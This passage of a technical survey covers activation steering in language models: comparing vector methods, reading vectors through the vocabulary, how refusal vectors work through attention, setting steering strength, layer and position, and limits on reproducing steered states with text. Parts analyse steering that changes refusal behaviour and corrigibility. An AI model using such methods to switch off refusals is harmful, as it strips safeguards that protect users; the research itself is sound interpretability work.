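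The training data put the difference of means at a disadvantage. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive responses, while the Gemma model wrote the negative ones. The positive instructions also matched the concept's genre, while the negative ones came from all genres. The difference of means for a programming concept therefore includes "code" and "written by GPT-4o mini" as well as the concept. A classifier that only counted words reached a detection score of 0.914, so the sets were easy to tell apart by vocabulary. The SAE latents were also at a disadvantage, because many of their automatic labels describe single tokens rather than broader ideas.

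Xenos and colleagues compared a newer set of methods in three models. These are their results for Gemma 2 9B, with scores out of 100 except on AxBench:

| Method | Truthfulness | AxBench (0–2) | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Difference of means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Principal components | 85.7 | 0.53 | 72.7 | 77.5 |
| Linear-AcT (rescales and shifts each coordinate) | 81.6 | 0.48 | 76.7 | 51.6 |
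| Their method, fixed settings | 89.3 | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
| Their method, tuned for each concept | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

Here principal components do slightly better than the difference of means on AxBench. Wu and colleagues found the opposite, so the ranking of the simple methods depends on details of the set-up. The tuned version of the new method has two more settings to adjust than the difference of means. With those settings fixed, it keeps a clear lead on three benchmarks but loses it on personality. Prompting is still best on AxBench, but steering beats it on the other three benchmarks.

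### Reading a vector through the vocabulary

The logit lens works on a steering vector as well as on an activation. It ranks tokens by uₖ · v, the dot product of each token's unembedding vector uₖ with the steering vector v. The highest-ranked tokens are those the steering vector would promote most if it reached the output unchanged.

The lists are sometimes easy to interpret. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) found words for caution, in several languages, in the lists for safe-behaviour vectors, but nothing readable in those for its other tasks. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained vectors on mathematical word problems in Llama 3.1 8B. The vector at layer 2 promoted programming terms, the one at layer 17 promoted words about checking steps, and the one at layer 30 promoted connectives such as "because" and "therefore". However,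 a language model sorted the top 50 tokens into topics, which makes it easy to find a pattern. Thirty layers follow layer 2, so the programming terms may also have little to do with that vector's effect. *SV-Detect* (2026), which uses steering vectors to recognise AI-written text, warns that readings at any single layer are noisy, so it relies on patterns that recur across layers.

Such readings can still help predict whether steering will succeed. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a logit-lens measure ranked concepts by how well they could be steered, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. The proposed explanation is that a vector must give a high score to a target token for steering to work. This fits concepts with an obvious target word better than it fits refusal or a personality trait, which can be expressed in many different words.

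Much of a steering vector may lie in directions that barely affect the output layer's results, as Acharya and colleagues found for concept vectors at the final layer. The same measurement would be less informative for a vector from a middle layer, because later layers convert it into other vectors before the output layer.

### How a refusal vector acts through attention

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced this conversion for refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. A steering vector could change the weights an attention head gives to other positions, or the values the head copies from them.

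Suppose the vector λv is present at every position. Position i then receives from one head

Σⱼ aᵢⱼcⱼ (g ⊙ hⱼ)M + λ (Σⱼ aᵢⱼcⱼ) (g ⊙ v)M

where aᵢⱼ are the attention weights, g holds the gains of RMSNorm, cⱼ is the factor by which RMSNorm rescales position j, and the matrix M turns a normalised activation into what the head writes. The second term always points along (g ⊙ v)M, whatever the prompt. Cheng and colleagues call this the steering value vector. The weights sum to 1, so if the positions have similar norms, even the length of this term hardly depends on where the head attends.

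To test how much each route matters, they steered the model while holding some quantities fixed at what they were without steering. Freezing all attention weights reduced the steering effect by only 8.83% on average, whereas freezing the attention values reduced it by 64%. Removing just the steering value vectors reduced it by 47%, and removing the steering vector from the feedforward blocks' input reduced it by 45%. Refusal steering in these models therefore works mainly by changing what heads copy and what feedforward blocks compute, rather than by redirecting attention. A vector added at a single position could behave differently, because its influence on later positions would depend on how much they attend to that position.

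The steering value vectors can also be read through the unembedding, often more clearly than the steering vector itself. For one optimised vector in Gemma, the direct reading gave fragments such as "httphttps", while the value vector from one head gave "prohibition" and "forbidding". Cheng and colleagues selected these words from each list's top 20 and reversed the sign of some vectors, so the examples look tidier than the full lists. Still, they show how a vector can have a meaningful effect even when its direct reading is nonsense.

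### Most coordinates can be zero

Cheng and colleagues also set coordinates of the vectors to zero, starting with those the model's output was least sensitive to. The vectors kept most of their effect with about 85% of the coordinates zeroed in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. In one test, a difference-of-means vector in Llama lost only about 5% of its effect when all but 9 of its 3,072 coordinates were zeroed.

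Cheng and colleagues found that steering still worked after they set a random 40% of a vector's coordinates to zero, and after they removed the smallest 80%. Geometry partly explains why. The random cut leaves the vector about 39 degrees from its original direction. Removing the smallest 80% turns it no further if the coordinates are roughly Gaussian, because the largest 20% hold about 65% of the squared length. Geometry does not explain the result with nine coordinates, which may arise because the later layers respond to a few coordinates far more than to the rest.

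A feature can involve every coordinate, so a vector with few non-zero coordinates isn't necessarily made of few features. The result also depends on the coordinate axes that training happened to favour.

### Steering vectors and the main directions of variance

In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared optimised vectors with the principal components of activations. They trained one vector per layer to make a base model imitate a copy of itself that reinforcement learning had improved at tasks such as mathematics and coding. On most tasks, these vectors recovered over 85% of the improvement. Only 1% to 2% of their squared length lay in the top 10% of principal components, compared with 10% for a random direction. Vectors confined to the top 30% of components did not recover the improvement.

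One possible reason is that the same addition is a much larger departure from normal along a low-variance direction than along a high-variance one. An addition of length 1 is ten standard deviations if the activations' standard deviation along that direction is 0.1, but a tenth of a standard deviation if it is 10. Later layers may also use the high-variance directions for content that a fixed vector would disturb.

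This result need not hold for a difference of means. With n prompts in each set, the sampling error of the difference has covariance 2W/n, where W is the covariance of the activations within each set, so the error is largest where the activations vary most. If the top tenth of components accounts for 60% of the variance within each set, it also accounts for about 60% of the expected squared error. A difference of means from few prompts will therefore lean towards the leading components, whatever the concept.

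Whether a steering vector v lies along a leading principal component also depends on the texts used for PCA. In a mixture of equal numbers of positive and negative prompts, the shift v between the two averages adds a variance of ‖v‖²/4 along v, which may be enough to make v a leading component. In general text, where the concept is rare, there may be almost no variance along v.

### Why an SAE misreads a steering vector

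When a steering vector is passed through an SAE, the latent activations can come mostly from the SAE's bias terms rather than from the vector. Mayne and colleagues tested a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, at layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B. The two strongest latents had values of 95.04 and 36.34. When they put in a vector of zeros instead, the same two latents had values of 89.06 and 35.94.

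An SAE computes a latent's strength by taking a dot product with the activation, adding a learned constant, and setting low results to zero. Natural activations at this layer all have a large negative component along the first latent's direction, and the SAE has learned a constant of 86.2 to cancel it. The steering vector is the difference between two average activations, so it lacks this shared component, but the SAE still adds the constant. Scaling the vector up to the norm of a normal activation doesn't restore the component. The steering vector is off-distribution for the SAE both in its norm and in its missing shared components.

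The second problem is that latents can't be negative. Of the latents active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were more active on the negative prompts, so the steering vector should contain them with a minus sign. The SAE instead gives them a strength of zero, and it can also activate a different latent in their place. For example, one latent that was active mainly on the negative prompts has a cosine of −0.82 with another that was rarely active on either kind. Subtracting the first moves the vector in roughly the same direction as adding the second, so the second appears in the decomposition even though it has little to do with the prompts.

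Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the activations first and subtracting afterwards. Writing ē⁺ and ē⁻ for the average reconstruction errors on the two sets, we get

v = Σₖ (s̄ₖ⁺ − s̄ₖ⁻) wₖ + (ē⁺ − ē⁻)

The SAE then receives only natural activations, and the coefficients can have either sign. The drawback is the last term, because an error that is small compared with an activation can be large compared with a steering vector. Averaging removes only the part of the error that is unrelated to the concept.

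### Do different methods find the same direction?

Cheng and colleagues compared three steering vectors for refusal at the same layer, one a difference of means and two optimised. Their pairwise cosines were between 0.10 and 0.42. In spaces of 2,000 to 3,000 dimensions, random vectors typically have cosines of about 0.02, so the three vectors were related but far from identical. They still worked through largely the same parts of the model. About a tenth of the connections between components reproduced 85% of each vector's effect, and the sets of connections for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more. A set found with one vector also worked for the others, while random sets of twice the size did not.

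Changing the training prompts can have a similar effect to changing the method. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that seven types of training prompt gave vectors that pointed in different directions but performed similarly overall.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) give a mathematical reason in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Adding a small vector λv to an activation changes the logits by about λJv, where J is the Jacobian from the activation to the logits. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect to first order, so behaviour alone can't identify a unique direction. The low effective rank that Fernando and Guitchounts measured suggests that Jv₀ is close to zero for many directions. But J changes with the prompt, so a direction that has little effect on one prompt may matter for another.

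Their experiments are less convincing. In two models and for five traits, the difference of means and the first principal component had cosines between −0.54 and +0.32, yet texts steered with either one received similar trait scores. The researchers conclude that the vectors are equivalent, but two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 point partly in opposite directions, and we would also expect similar scores if neither vector changed the trait much.

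Cai and colleagues have better evidence that quite different vectors can work. They trained several sets of vectors in turn, requiring each new set to be perpendicular to the earlier ones at every layer. Each set was trained and used without the others. On a science test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the first set reached 67.5% accuracy and the eighth reached 62.0%. These vectors all imitate reinforcement learning, so the result may not extend to a concept such as politeness.

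A concept may also need several directions because it takes different forms. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) divides the activations with and without a concept into clusters and computes a vector from each source cluster to each target cluster. The usual single vector is a weighted average of these vectors. If two kinds of prompt need perpendicular shifts of length 1, the average shift has length 0.71 and lies 45 degrees from both. With K clusters on each side, the cluster-to-cluster vectors differ from their average in at most 2K − 2 dimensions, which is very few compared with the width of the stream.

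Measurements also suggest that optimised vectors vary mainly along a few dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) analysed 2,451 sets of such vectors, covering 99 concepts, at layer 9 of Gemma 2B. On average, the first principal component explained 79% of the variance within a set, and the first three explained 95%. The perpendicular solutions that Cai and colleagues found are compatible with this result, because their method forced the later vectors away from the directions that training would otherwise have produced.

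### Random directions as a control

Steering might change the output because adding any vector of that length disturbs the model, rather than because of the chosen direction. The usual check is to add a random vector of the same length, so that only the direction differs. *Steering Awareness* (2025) does this by scaling a random direction to the norm of its difference of means.

Outperforming a random vector of the same length is weak evidence that a steering vector represents its intended concept. Large changes in random directions have little effect on a model, so any vector that resembles the difference between two ordinary texts will probably have more effect than a random one. For this reason, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used average differences between unrelated texts when they measured error-correction exponents. For steering, one could shuffle the labels of the contrast prompts,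 recompute the difference of means and scale it to the original length. The resulting vector would have the same kinds of variation as the real one but, on average, would not represent the concept.

Venkatesh and Kurapath took a steering vector and added a random vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The trait scores changed by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. This is good evidence that small random additions do little harm, but it does not show that the random directions can steer, which would have to be tested by adding them without the steering vector.

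## How strongly to steer, and at which layer and position

Once researchers have a steering direction, they must choose how far to push along it, and at which layer and token positions. They usually set the strength by multiplying the vector by a single number α. Adding the scaled vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation, by amounts that differ between tokens.

### Splitting an addition into angle and norm

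Let x be an activation with norm r, and let s be the steering vector scaled to length 1. If c is the cosine between them, we can write x as a part along s and a part along a unit vector e at right angles to s:

x = r (c s + √(1 − c²) e)

Adding αs changes only the part along s:

x + αs = (rc + α) s + r√(1 − c²) e

Suppose we want the result to have a cosine of γ with s. The part along s must then be γ/√(1 − γ²) times as long as the part along e, which gives

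α = r [γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c]

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) derives this formula and uses it to set α separately for each token. The new norm is r√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²).

If an activation has norm 20 and is at right angles to the steering direction (c = 0), α must be about 11.5 to reach a cosine of 0.5 with that direction. Adding the steering vector then turns the activation by 30 degrees and lengthens it to 23.1, or by about 15%. Steering to a cosine of 0.1 would lengthen it by only 0.5%, and to 0.7 by 40%.

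The same α = 11.5 has a different effect on other tokens. An activation of norm 40 reaches a cosine of 0.28, while one of norm 10 reaches 0.76. An activation of norm 20 that starts at c = −0.2 ends at 0.36.

### Addition, renormalised addition and rotation

Aparin and Gaintseva compare six ways of moving an activation towards s. All of them stay in the plane that contains x and s.

| Method | Result | Keeps the norm | Same final cosine at every token |
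|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | x + αs, with one α for all tokens | no | no |
| Renormalised addition | the same, rescaled to norm r | yes | no |
| Matched addition | x + αs, with α from the formula above | no | yes |
| Spherical steering | r (γs + √(1 − γ²) e) | yes | yes |
| Fixed rotation | x turned towards s by the same angle at every token | yes | no |
| Scaled rotation | β times the result of spherical steering | only if β = 1 | yes |

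Matched addition and spherical steering produce vectors that point in the same direction and differ only in length. In the example with norm 20 and γ = 0.5, matched addition leaves the part along e at 20, while spherical steering shrinks it to 17.3 so that the total norm stays at 20 when the part along s is included.

Many vectors have the target norm and the target cosine with s. Spherical steering picks the one closest to x, because it does not turn the remainder e. Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether this matters by turning the remainder by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, while holding the norm and the cosine fixed. Perplexity rose by 22% to 23% on average, and by 32% to 43% when they turned it towards principal components of the activations. COAST, one of several rotation methods that *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) reviews, searches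 the vectors with the target cosine for the one that should change other features least, rather than simply taking the closest.

### Concepts lie in direction, but the norm affects fluency

Aparin and Gaintseva tested seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets, one on truthfulness, two on sentiment and one on toxicity. They trained linear probes on raw activations, on activations rescaled to norm 1, and on the norm alone. In all 28 combinations of model and dataset, rescaling changed the probe's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Probes trained on the norm alone reached 45% to 58% accuracy, where guessing gives about 50%.

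For most of these models, rescaling is a mild test. At the layer they steered, the norm at the last prompt token varied by only 6% to 9% of its mean in the Llama and Qwen models, so rescaling hardly changed the data. Gemma 2 9B is more informative because its norms varied by 53%, and rescaling made little difference there too. (Gemma 2 9B is also an exception to the thin shell that other studies found around the origin.)

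In the steering tests, each direction was a difference of means computed from 256 pairs and was applied three quarters of the way through the model. Scaled rotation made it possible to change the norm while holding the cosine γ fixed. The table shows perplexity on ordinary text as a multiple of the unsteered model's, and the average gain on the four concept tests in percentage points.

| Target cosine γ | Perplexity, norm × 0.9 | Perplexity, norm kept | Perplexity, norm × 1.2 | Gain, norm kept | Gain, norm × 1.2 |
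|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

At γ = 0.7, lengthening the activation by 20% reduces the rise in perplexity from 152-fold to 84-fold and barely changes the concept score. Matched addition, which lengthens activations automatically, was also much more stable than spherical steering at high settings. Strictly preserving the norm therefore harms fluency when steering is strong, but the model is unusable even with the longer activation. At γ = 0.3, where steering already achieves most of its gain, changing the norm makes almost no difference.

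Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the norm limits how much information an activation can hold, so a strong concept at a fixed norm leaves less room for the context. This effect can't come through the next block's input, because normalisation makes that input the same for every β. A longer activation may help because the vectors that later blocks add change its direction less, so any unsuitable vectors they add in response to the steered input do less damage.

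In their other comparisons, addition and renormalised addition, with one α for all tokens, gave very similar results, so changing the norm is not the main danger. Preserving the norm is not enough to prevent damage either, since fixed rotation also preserves it but caused much higher perplexity than renormalised addition at the same average cosine. The first token of the text may explain this difference, though they did not test this. Its activation can be so long that addition hardly changes its direction, whereas rotation turns it as far as any other activation and could disrupt the token's role as an attention sink.

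These results come from one layer per model and one way of computing the direction, so the best combination of angle and norm could differ elsewhere.

### The case for preserving the norm

*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) argues for rotating activations because, after RMSNorm, a block receives only the activation's direction. A rotation angle is also easier to set than a coefficient that depends on the layer's norm. Adding a vector can only turn an activation by less than 180 degrees, and removing a direction always puts the activation at 90 degrees to it. Rotation can reach any angle in a fixed plane defined by the feature direction and one other axis. Vu and Nguyen prefer to rotate the normalised copy that a block reads, which leaves the residual stream itself unchanged at that point.

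The RMSNorm argument supports controlling the angle, but it does not show that the norm must stay the same. If RMSNorm removes differences in norm from a block's input, changing the norm does not harm that input.

*Selective Steering* (2026) makes the strongest claim for preserving the norm. In its tests on refusal, a norm-preserving rotation changed the models' behaviour far more reliably than an existing implementation of Angular Steering that does not preserve the norm, even with the same layer selection. The paper attributes that implementation's failure to activations with unnatural norms. However, the models steered with it mostly kept refusing as before, whereas badly disrupted activations would more likely have produced incoherent text. The implementation may instead have steered too weakly.

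Dalili and colleagues also restore the norm after steering, because norms vary little within a layer. In eight models, the norm's standard deviation after the first three layers was at most 14.6% of the mean. Replacing spherical with Euclidean geometry in their method lowered its TruthfulQA score from 63.6% to 61.5% in Llama 3.1 8B, a small difference given the variation between runs. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.5% to 15.1%. But the change also affected how the method decides whether to steer a prompt, so much of that drop came from steering prompts that didn't need it.

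A comparison of existing steering methods shows no clear advantage for rotation over addition. In the same model, addition raised the TruthfulQA score from 43.0% to 61.0%, and a spherical method, which rotates the activation and keeps its norm, raised it to 63.5%. GSM8K accuracy fell from 48.7% to 15.8% with addition and to 1.0% with the spherical method. The comparison did not match the two methods for angle, but keeping the norm did not protect the model's other abilities.

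### How the output changes with strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a simplified model whose logits depend linearly on the activation and which has learned its training data perfectly. If α multiplies an unscaled difference of means, the probability of token z becomes

p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σⱼ p(j) exp(αM(j))

Here M(z) is the average log-probability of z after the positive contexts minus its average after the negative ones. A token's probability rises as long as its M is above the current average over all tokens, and then falls. Suppose we steer towards joy, with three possible next tokens and made-up starting probabilities:

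| Token | M | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 3 | α = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0 | 90.0% | 54.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| "happy" | 2 | 9.9% | 44.3% | 81.6% | 19.7% |
| "ecstatic" | 3 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 16.6% | 80.3% |

Steering too strongly shifts probability from "happy" to "ecstatic", even though "happy" belongs to the target concept. At very high strengths, only the token with the largest M remains likely, whatever the context. The best strength is therefore intermediate, and it varies with the prompt because the starting probabilities do. This is one reason to set the strength for each token, as the method based on attracting basins does.

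For a small steering strength α, the model's average loss on its training data rises by α² times half the variance of M. Doubling a small α therefore quadruples the increase in loss. The probability of the concept grows roughly in proportion to α, so weak steering adds little loss relative to its effect.

Unlike this model, a real transformer normalises its activations. When α is very large, the steering vector dominates the stream. The final logits then depend only on the vector's direction, not on the prompt, and the loss stops rising.

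Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these predictions on eleven models and twelve concepts. Loss on a million tokens of web text followed a U shape around α = 0 and levelled off at large strengths. At α = 200, the most likely tokens for joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". The share of responses in which another model detected the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve. In some exceptions, punctuation became the most likely token and the text degenerated.

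### Why one α means different things at different depths

Activation norms usually grow with depth, so steering with a fixed α changes the direction of later activations less. An unscaled difference of means partly compensates for this, because differences between activations tend to grow along with their norms.

Strengths don't transfer between models either. For their additive baselines, Dalili and colleagues searched strengths of 3 to 4 for Mistral 7B, 4 to 6 for Llama 3.1 8B, 13 to 16 for Qwen2.5 7B and 20 to 23 for Falcon 7B, and also tried a strength of 1 in each model. Aparin and Gaintseva had to search a much wider range of α for Gemma than for the other models to reach the same average cosine.

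Reporting the angle, or the ratio of α to the typical norm at that layer, is therefore more useful. The number of steered layers also matters, because additions accumulate in the stream. Adding the same vector at ten layers contributes a total of 10α along that direction, not counting what the blocks in between add or remove.

Even equal angles need not have equal effects, because more layers follow an early addition and can flatten it out.

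### Choosing a layer

Steering at a middle layer, a common default, can fail. *TopoSteer* (2026) reports that a difference-of-means vector had little effect at the early layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, improved performance at layer 15, and reduced it below the unsteered level at some other layers. In a demonstration in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, steering at the middle layer had no effect in Gemma 2 2B or OLMo 2 1B, but steering at a layer selected using a logit-lens measure redirected the models' completions. Across five models, this measure's ranking of layers correlated at 0.63 to 0.92 with how well steering worked at each layer.

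Cai and colleagues trained one fixed vector at a single layer to imitate the effects of reinforcement learning, and compared it with two ways of changing that layer's weights. The weight changes worked at every depth they tested, but the vector worked well at lower and middle layers and worse near the output. Longer training did not close the gap. Gradients were about the same size at early and late layers, so weak gradients do not explain it.

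Adding a fixed vector near the output leaves few blocks to adapt its effect to the context. If we add αs at the last layer and ignore normalisation, the logit of token k changes by α(uₖ · s) at every position. A vector for joy would promote "happy" even where the grammar requires a verb. If we add the vector earlier, the later blocks can make its effect depend on the context.

Cai and colleagues tested a steering strength that depends on the current activation. The direction stayed the same at every token, but a small learned function set how much to add. This improved the results at all four late layers they tried. A version with the same number of parameters but a constant strength did not give the same improvement. At late layers, the learned strengths clustered near 0 and 1, so the vector was either almost off or almost fully on. At earlier layers, they spread over the whole range.

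*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives weaker evidence for earlier layers. It obtained better results by steering Llama 3.3 70B at layer 33 than at layer 50, although its SAE directions came from layer 50. The researchers suggest that steering earlier leaves more computation to process the change and possibly correct it. They picked the layer after seeing the results, which they note could introduce bias. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that steering at middle to late layers promoted tokens more closely related to the concept than steering at early layers did, so the earliest layers are not a safe default.

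The most direct way to choose a layer is to test steering at each one on held-out prompts, but this takes many runs. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) avoids these runs by using each layer's steering vector as a classifier. It steers only at layers where the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, exceeds 0.7 on the examples that produced the vector. This filter is reasonable, but a vector that detects a concept well may not steer well, as AxBench showed for probes. TopoSteer also needs no steering runs, but it scores each layer using the individual activation differences that are averaged to form the steering vector.

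The best layer can also depend on the prompt. *Where to Steer* (2026) finds the best layer for each training prompt by trying different layers, then trains a small network to predict the best layer for new prompts.

### One position, the whole prompt or every generated token

Studies also differ in which tokens they steer:

- *Where to Steer* adds its vector at the last token position.
- Taimeskhanov and colleagues steer every position of the prompt in their main experiments.
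- Dalili and colleagues start at the last prompt token and continue with each generated token.
- Cai and colleagues add the same vector at all positions.

A steering strength that works at one set of positions may be far too weak or too strong at another. A vector added at one position affects the prediction at that position directly, but it affects later tokens only through attention. If only the last prompt token is steered and a head gives that token 5% of its weight, the head copies only about 5% as much of the steering vector as it would if every position contained it. Steering the whole prompt changes the keys and values that all later tokens attend to, even if those tokens aren't steered. Steering each generated token renews the effect throughout the response.

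Steering at a single position can still be enough if the first generated words determine how the rest of the response goes. Finlayson and colleagues saw this in their refusal examples, where later tokens fell into the refusal basin without further steering. Repeated steering seems more likely to be necessary for a property such as tone, which has to persist through a long answer.

It can also help to leave some prompts unsteered. Dalili and colleagues compare the last prompt token's activation with the examples used to build the intervention, and weaken or switch off steering if the prompt is unlike them. Without this gate, their method reduced Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K accuracy from 48.7% to 1.3%. Adding the gate kept accuracy at 48.6% and lowered the TruthfulQA score only from 68.1% to 64.8%. The gate helps when a truthfulness vector is irrelevant to the prompt, but it doesn't prevent a relevant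 prompt from being steered too strongly.

### How an added vector disturbs attention

An attention head compares a query vector q from the current position with a key vector kⱼ from each position j. The dot product, divided by the square root of the head's dimension m, gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, study steering that adds a vector λρ to the query, which changes the score of position j by

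λ (ρ · kⱼ) / √m

The attention weights change only because ρ has different dot products with different keys, since the softmax would cancel a change that was the same for every score. When one token's score increases by 1 relative to another's, the ratio of the first token's attention weight to the second's is multiplied by about 2.7.

This can be harmful because attention heads usually concentrate on a few tokens. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of the attention. Luo and colleagues call these the focus tokens and the rest the tail. Stronger steering moved more attention from the focus tokens to the tail. On one mathematics problem, the steered model wrote that the prompt did not give the price of a pizza, although it did.

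Blocking all changes in attention would also block the steering, since a vector added to the query has no other way to act. Removing the directions that account for just 20% of the variation among keys already eliminated most of the effect. Luo and colleagues therefore remove only what moves attention from focus to tail. For each head, their method, called SKOP,

1. collects the differences between the keys of focus tokens and tail tokens on a set of ordinary tasks;
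2. finds the few directions that contain 90% of the squared length of these differences;
3. removes those directions from the steering vector, but only in the 20% of heads where the vector would disturb attention most.

The steering can still shift attention among the focus tokens. These are results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where a second model rated corrigibility from 1 to 4 and the other columns are percentages:

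| Method | TruthfulQA | Corrigibility | ARC (science questions) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.1 | 1.94 | 66.3 | 75.2 |
| Difference of means added to the residual stream | 76.8 | 2.79 | 25.0 | 14.0 |
| Vector added to queries | 66.1 | 3.22 | 34.2 | 22.5 |
| Vector added to queries, with SKOP | 65.9 | 3.19 | 65.0 | 66.6 |

Overall, SKOP kept over 95% of the effect of ordinary query steering and reduced the loss on other tasks by a factor of 5 to 7. The losses without SKOP were large partly because Luo and colleagues set each method's strength to maximise the steering score, then measured the other abilities at that strength. But SKOP kept the losses small across the whole range of strengths they tried.

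SKOP also helped with long texts. Steering the model with a vector to put its answer in quotation marks reduced its accuracy at retrieving a fact in 16,000 tokens from 97.8% to 72.6%. With SKOP, accuracy was 88.2%, and the model also followed the formatting rule more often. This test covered one model and one formatting rule.

Luo and colleagues leave steering in the residual stream to future work, because a vector there changes queries, keys, values and feedforward blocks together. We can still see part of what happens. Suppose the vector is present at every position and adds λa to each query and λb to each key. Ignoring normalisation and position encoding, the dot product becomes

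q · kⱼ + λ a · kⱼ + λ q · b + λ² a · b

The last two terms are the same for every position, so the softmax cancels them. The second term remains and disturbs attention exactly as query steering does. If only some positions contain the vector, the last two terms no longer cancel, and those positions gain or lose attention as a group.

When steering is applied in the residual stream, these shifts in attention may be mostly a side effect. Cheng and colleagues found that freezing the attention weights removed only about 9% of the effect of refusal steering. A projection might therefore prevent the shifts without weakening the steering much, though their result concerns only refusal.

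### Signs that a vector is too strong

The score for the target behaviour is not enough to judge steering by, because broken text can score well. In Falcon 7B, Dalili and colleagues found that adding a difference-of-means vector reduced the toxicity score from 0.255 to 0.076 but raised the perplexity of the generated text from 15 to 76. In another test, on Llama 3.1 8B, they stopped weakening the steering for activations that already pointed the desired way. The share of truthful answers rose from 75% to 82%, but the share of informative answers fell from 88% to 52%.

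Several measurements can reveal such damage:

- **Loss on ordinary text.** Run the steered model on text unrelated to the concept and compare its loss with the unsteered model's. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest setting a limit on the increase and choosing the strength with the greatest effect below it.
- **Dependence on the prompt.** If different prompts lead to nearly the same next-token probabilities, or a few tokens take almost all the probability, the vector has overwhelmed the context. Taimeskhanov and colleagues use this to find the upper end of the range worth searching.
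- **Unrelated tasks.** Mathematics problems and retrieval from long texts are sensitive tests because the model has to use exact details from the prompt.
- **How natural the output is.** *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measures how improbable the unsteered model finds the steered text, given a system prompt that asks for the desired behaviour. For two of its three methods, this value was lowest near the best steering strength.
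- **Length and repetition.** The same paper tracks the length of responses, and Dalili and colleagues count distinct word sequences. These checks are useful alongside the previous one, because a model can assign high probability to text that merely repeats itself.
- **Size of the change.** The angle and the change in norm at each token show whether an average strength hides a few extreme cases. They can warn of a problem before any text is generated, but a safe angle in one direction may be too large in another.

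## Whether any text could produce a steered activation

Researchers often steer a model to learn how it might behave, but most users can interact with a model only through text. Mishra and colleagues therefore asked whether any prompt could produce the same internal state as a steering vector. They proved that, under certain assumptions, almost surely no prompt can, even when the steering is weak.

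### The proof

The proof starts from the fact that text can produce only finitely many activations at a given layer. Different prompts also almost surely produce different activations, as Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025). For two prompts s and s′, they treat the squared distance between the last-token activations as a function of the model's parameters θ:

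D(θ) = ‖h(s; θ) − h(s′; θ)‖²

If every component of the model is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it exactly around each point, then D is analytic too. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve in a plane has no area. So if one choice of parameters separates the two prompts, almost all choices do.

Nikolaou and colleagues construct such a choice. If the prompts end in different tokens, they switch off all the blocks and give the two tokens different embeddings. If the last tokens match, they make one attention head copy information from the first position where the prompts differ. Random starting weights then give D = 0 with probability zero. Gradient descent does not change this, because its steps can stretch and bend a region of parameter space but almost never shrink it to zero volume.

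Mishra and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the distance between a natural activation and a steered one:

‖h(s′; θ) − (h(s; θ) + λv)‖²

A difference of means is one average of activations minus another, so it is also an analytic function of θ. Again, one choice of parameters that makes the distance positive is enough.

There is a simpler way to see most of this. If the vector enters at a single layer, everything below that layer is unaffected, so the steered activation is exactly the natural activation for the same tokens plus λv. It can equal another text's activation only if

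λv = h(s′) − h(s)

There are finitely many such differences, so the probability that a random vector equals one of them is zero. Even for a fixed vector, only finitely many strengths λ could produce a match. But a difference of means is not random, and people often use it at exactly λ = 1, so the longer proof is necessary.

If each set contains one prompt, then v = h(s⁺) − h(s⁻), and adding v to the activation of s⁻ gives exactly the activation of s⁺. The theorem excludes this case by requiring at least two prompts in each set. Mishra and colleagues also consider vectors chosen to produce a match at one position. Such a vector almost surely fails to produce a match at the next token, because it would also have to equal the difference between the activations there.

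### What the proof assumes

The proof that different prompts produce different activations requires the feedforward blocks to use analytic activation functions, such as GELU and SiLU but not ReLU. It also requires that the starting weights come from a continuous distribution and that training consist of a finite number of ordinary gradient steps. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, notes that the proof does not cover gradient clipping or low-precision updates.

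Mishra and colleagues also assume that no token position holds the same token in every prompt of a contrast set. Strictly speaking, chat prompts violate this assumption because they all begin with the same template markers. This is probably harmless, since markers shared by both sets tend to cancel in the difference of means.

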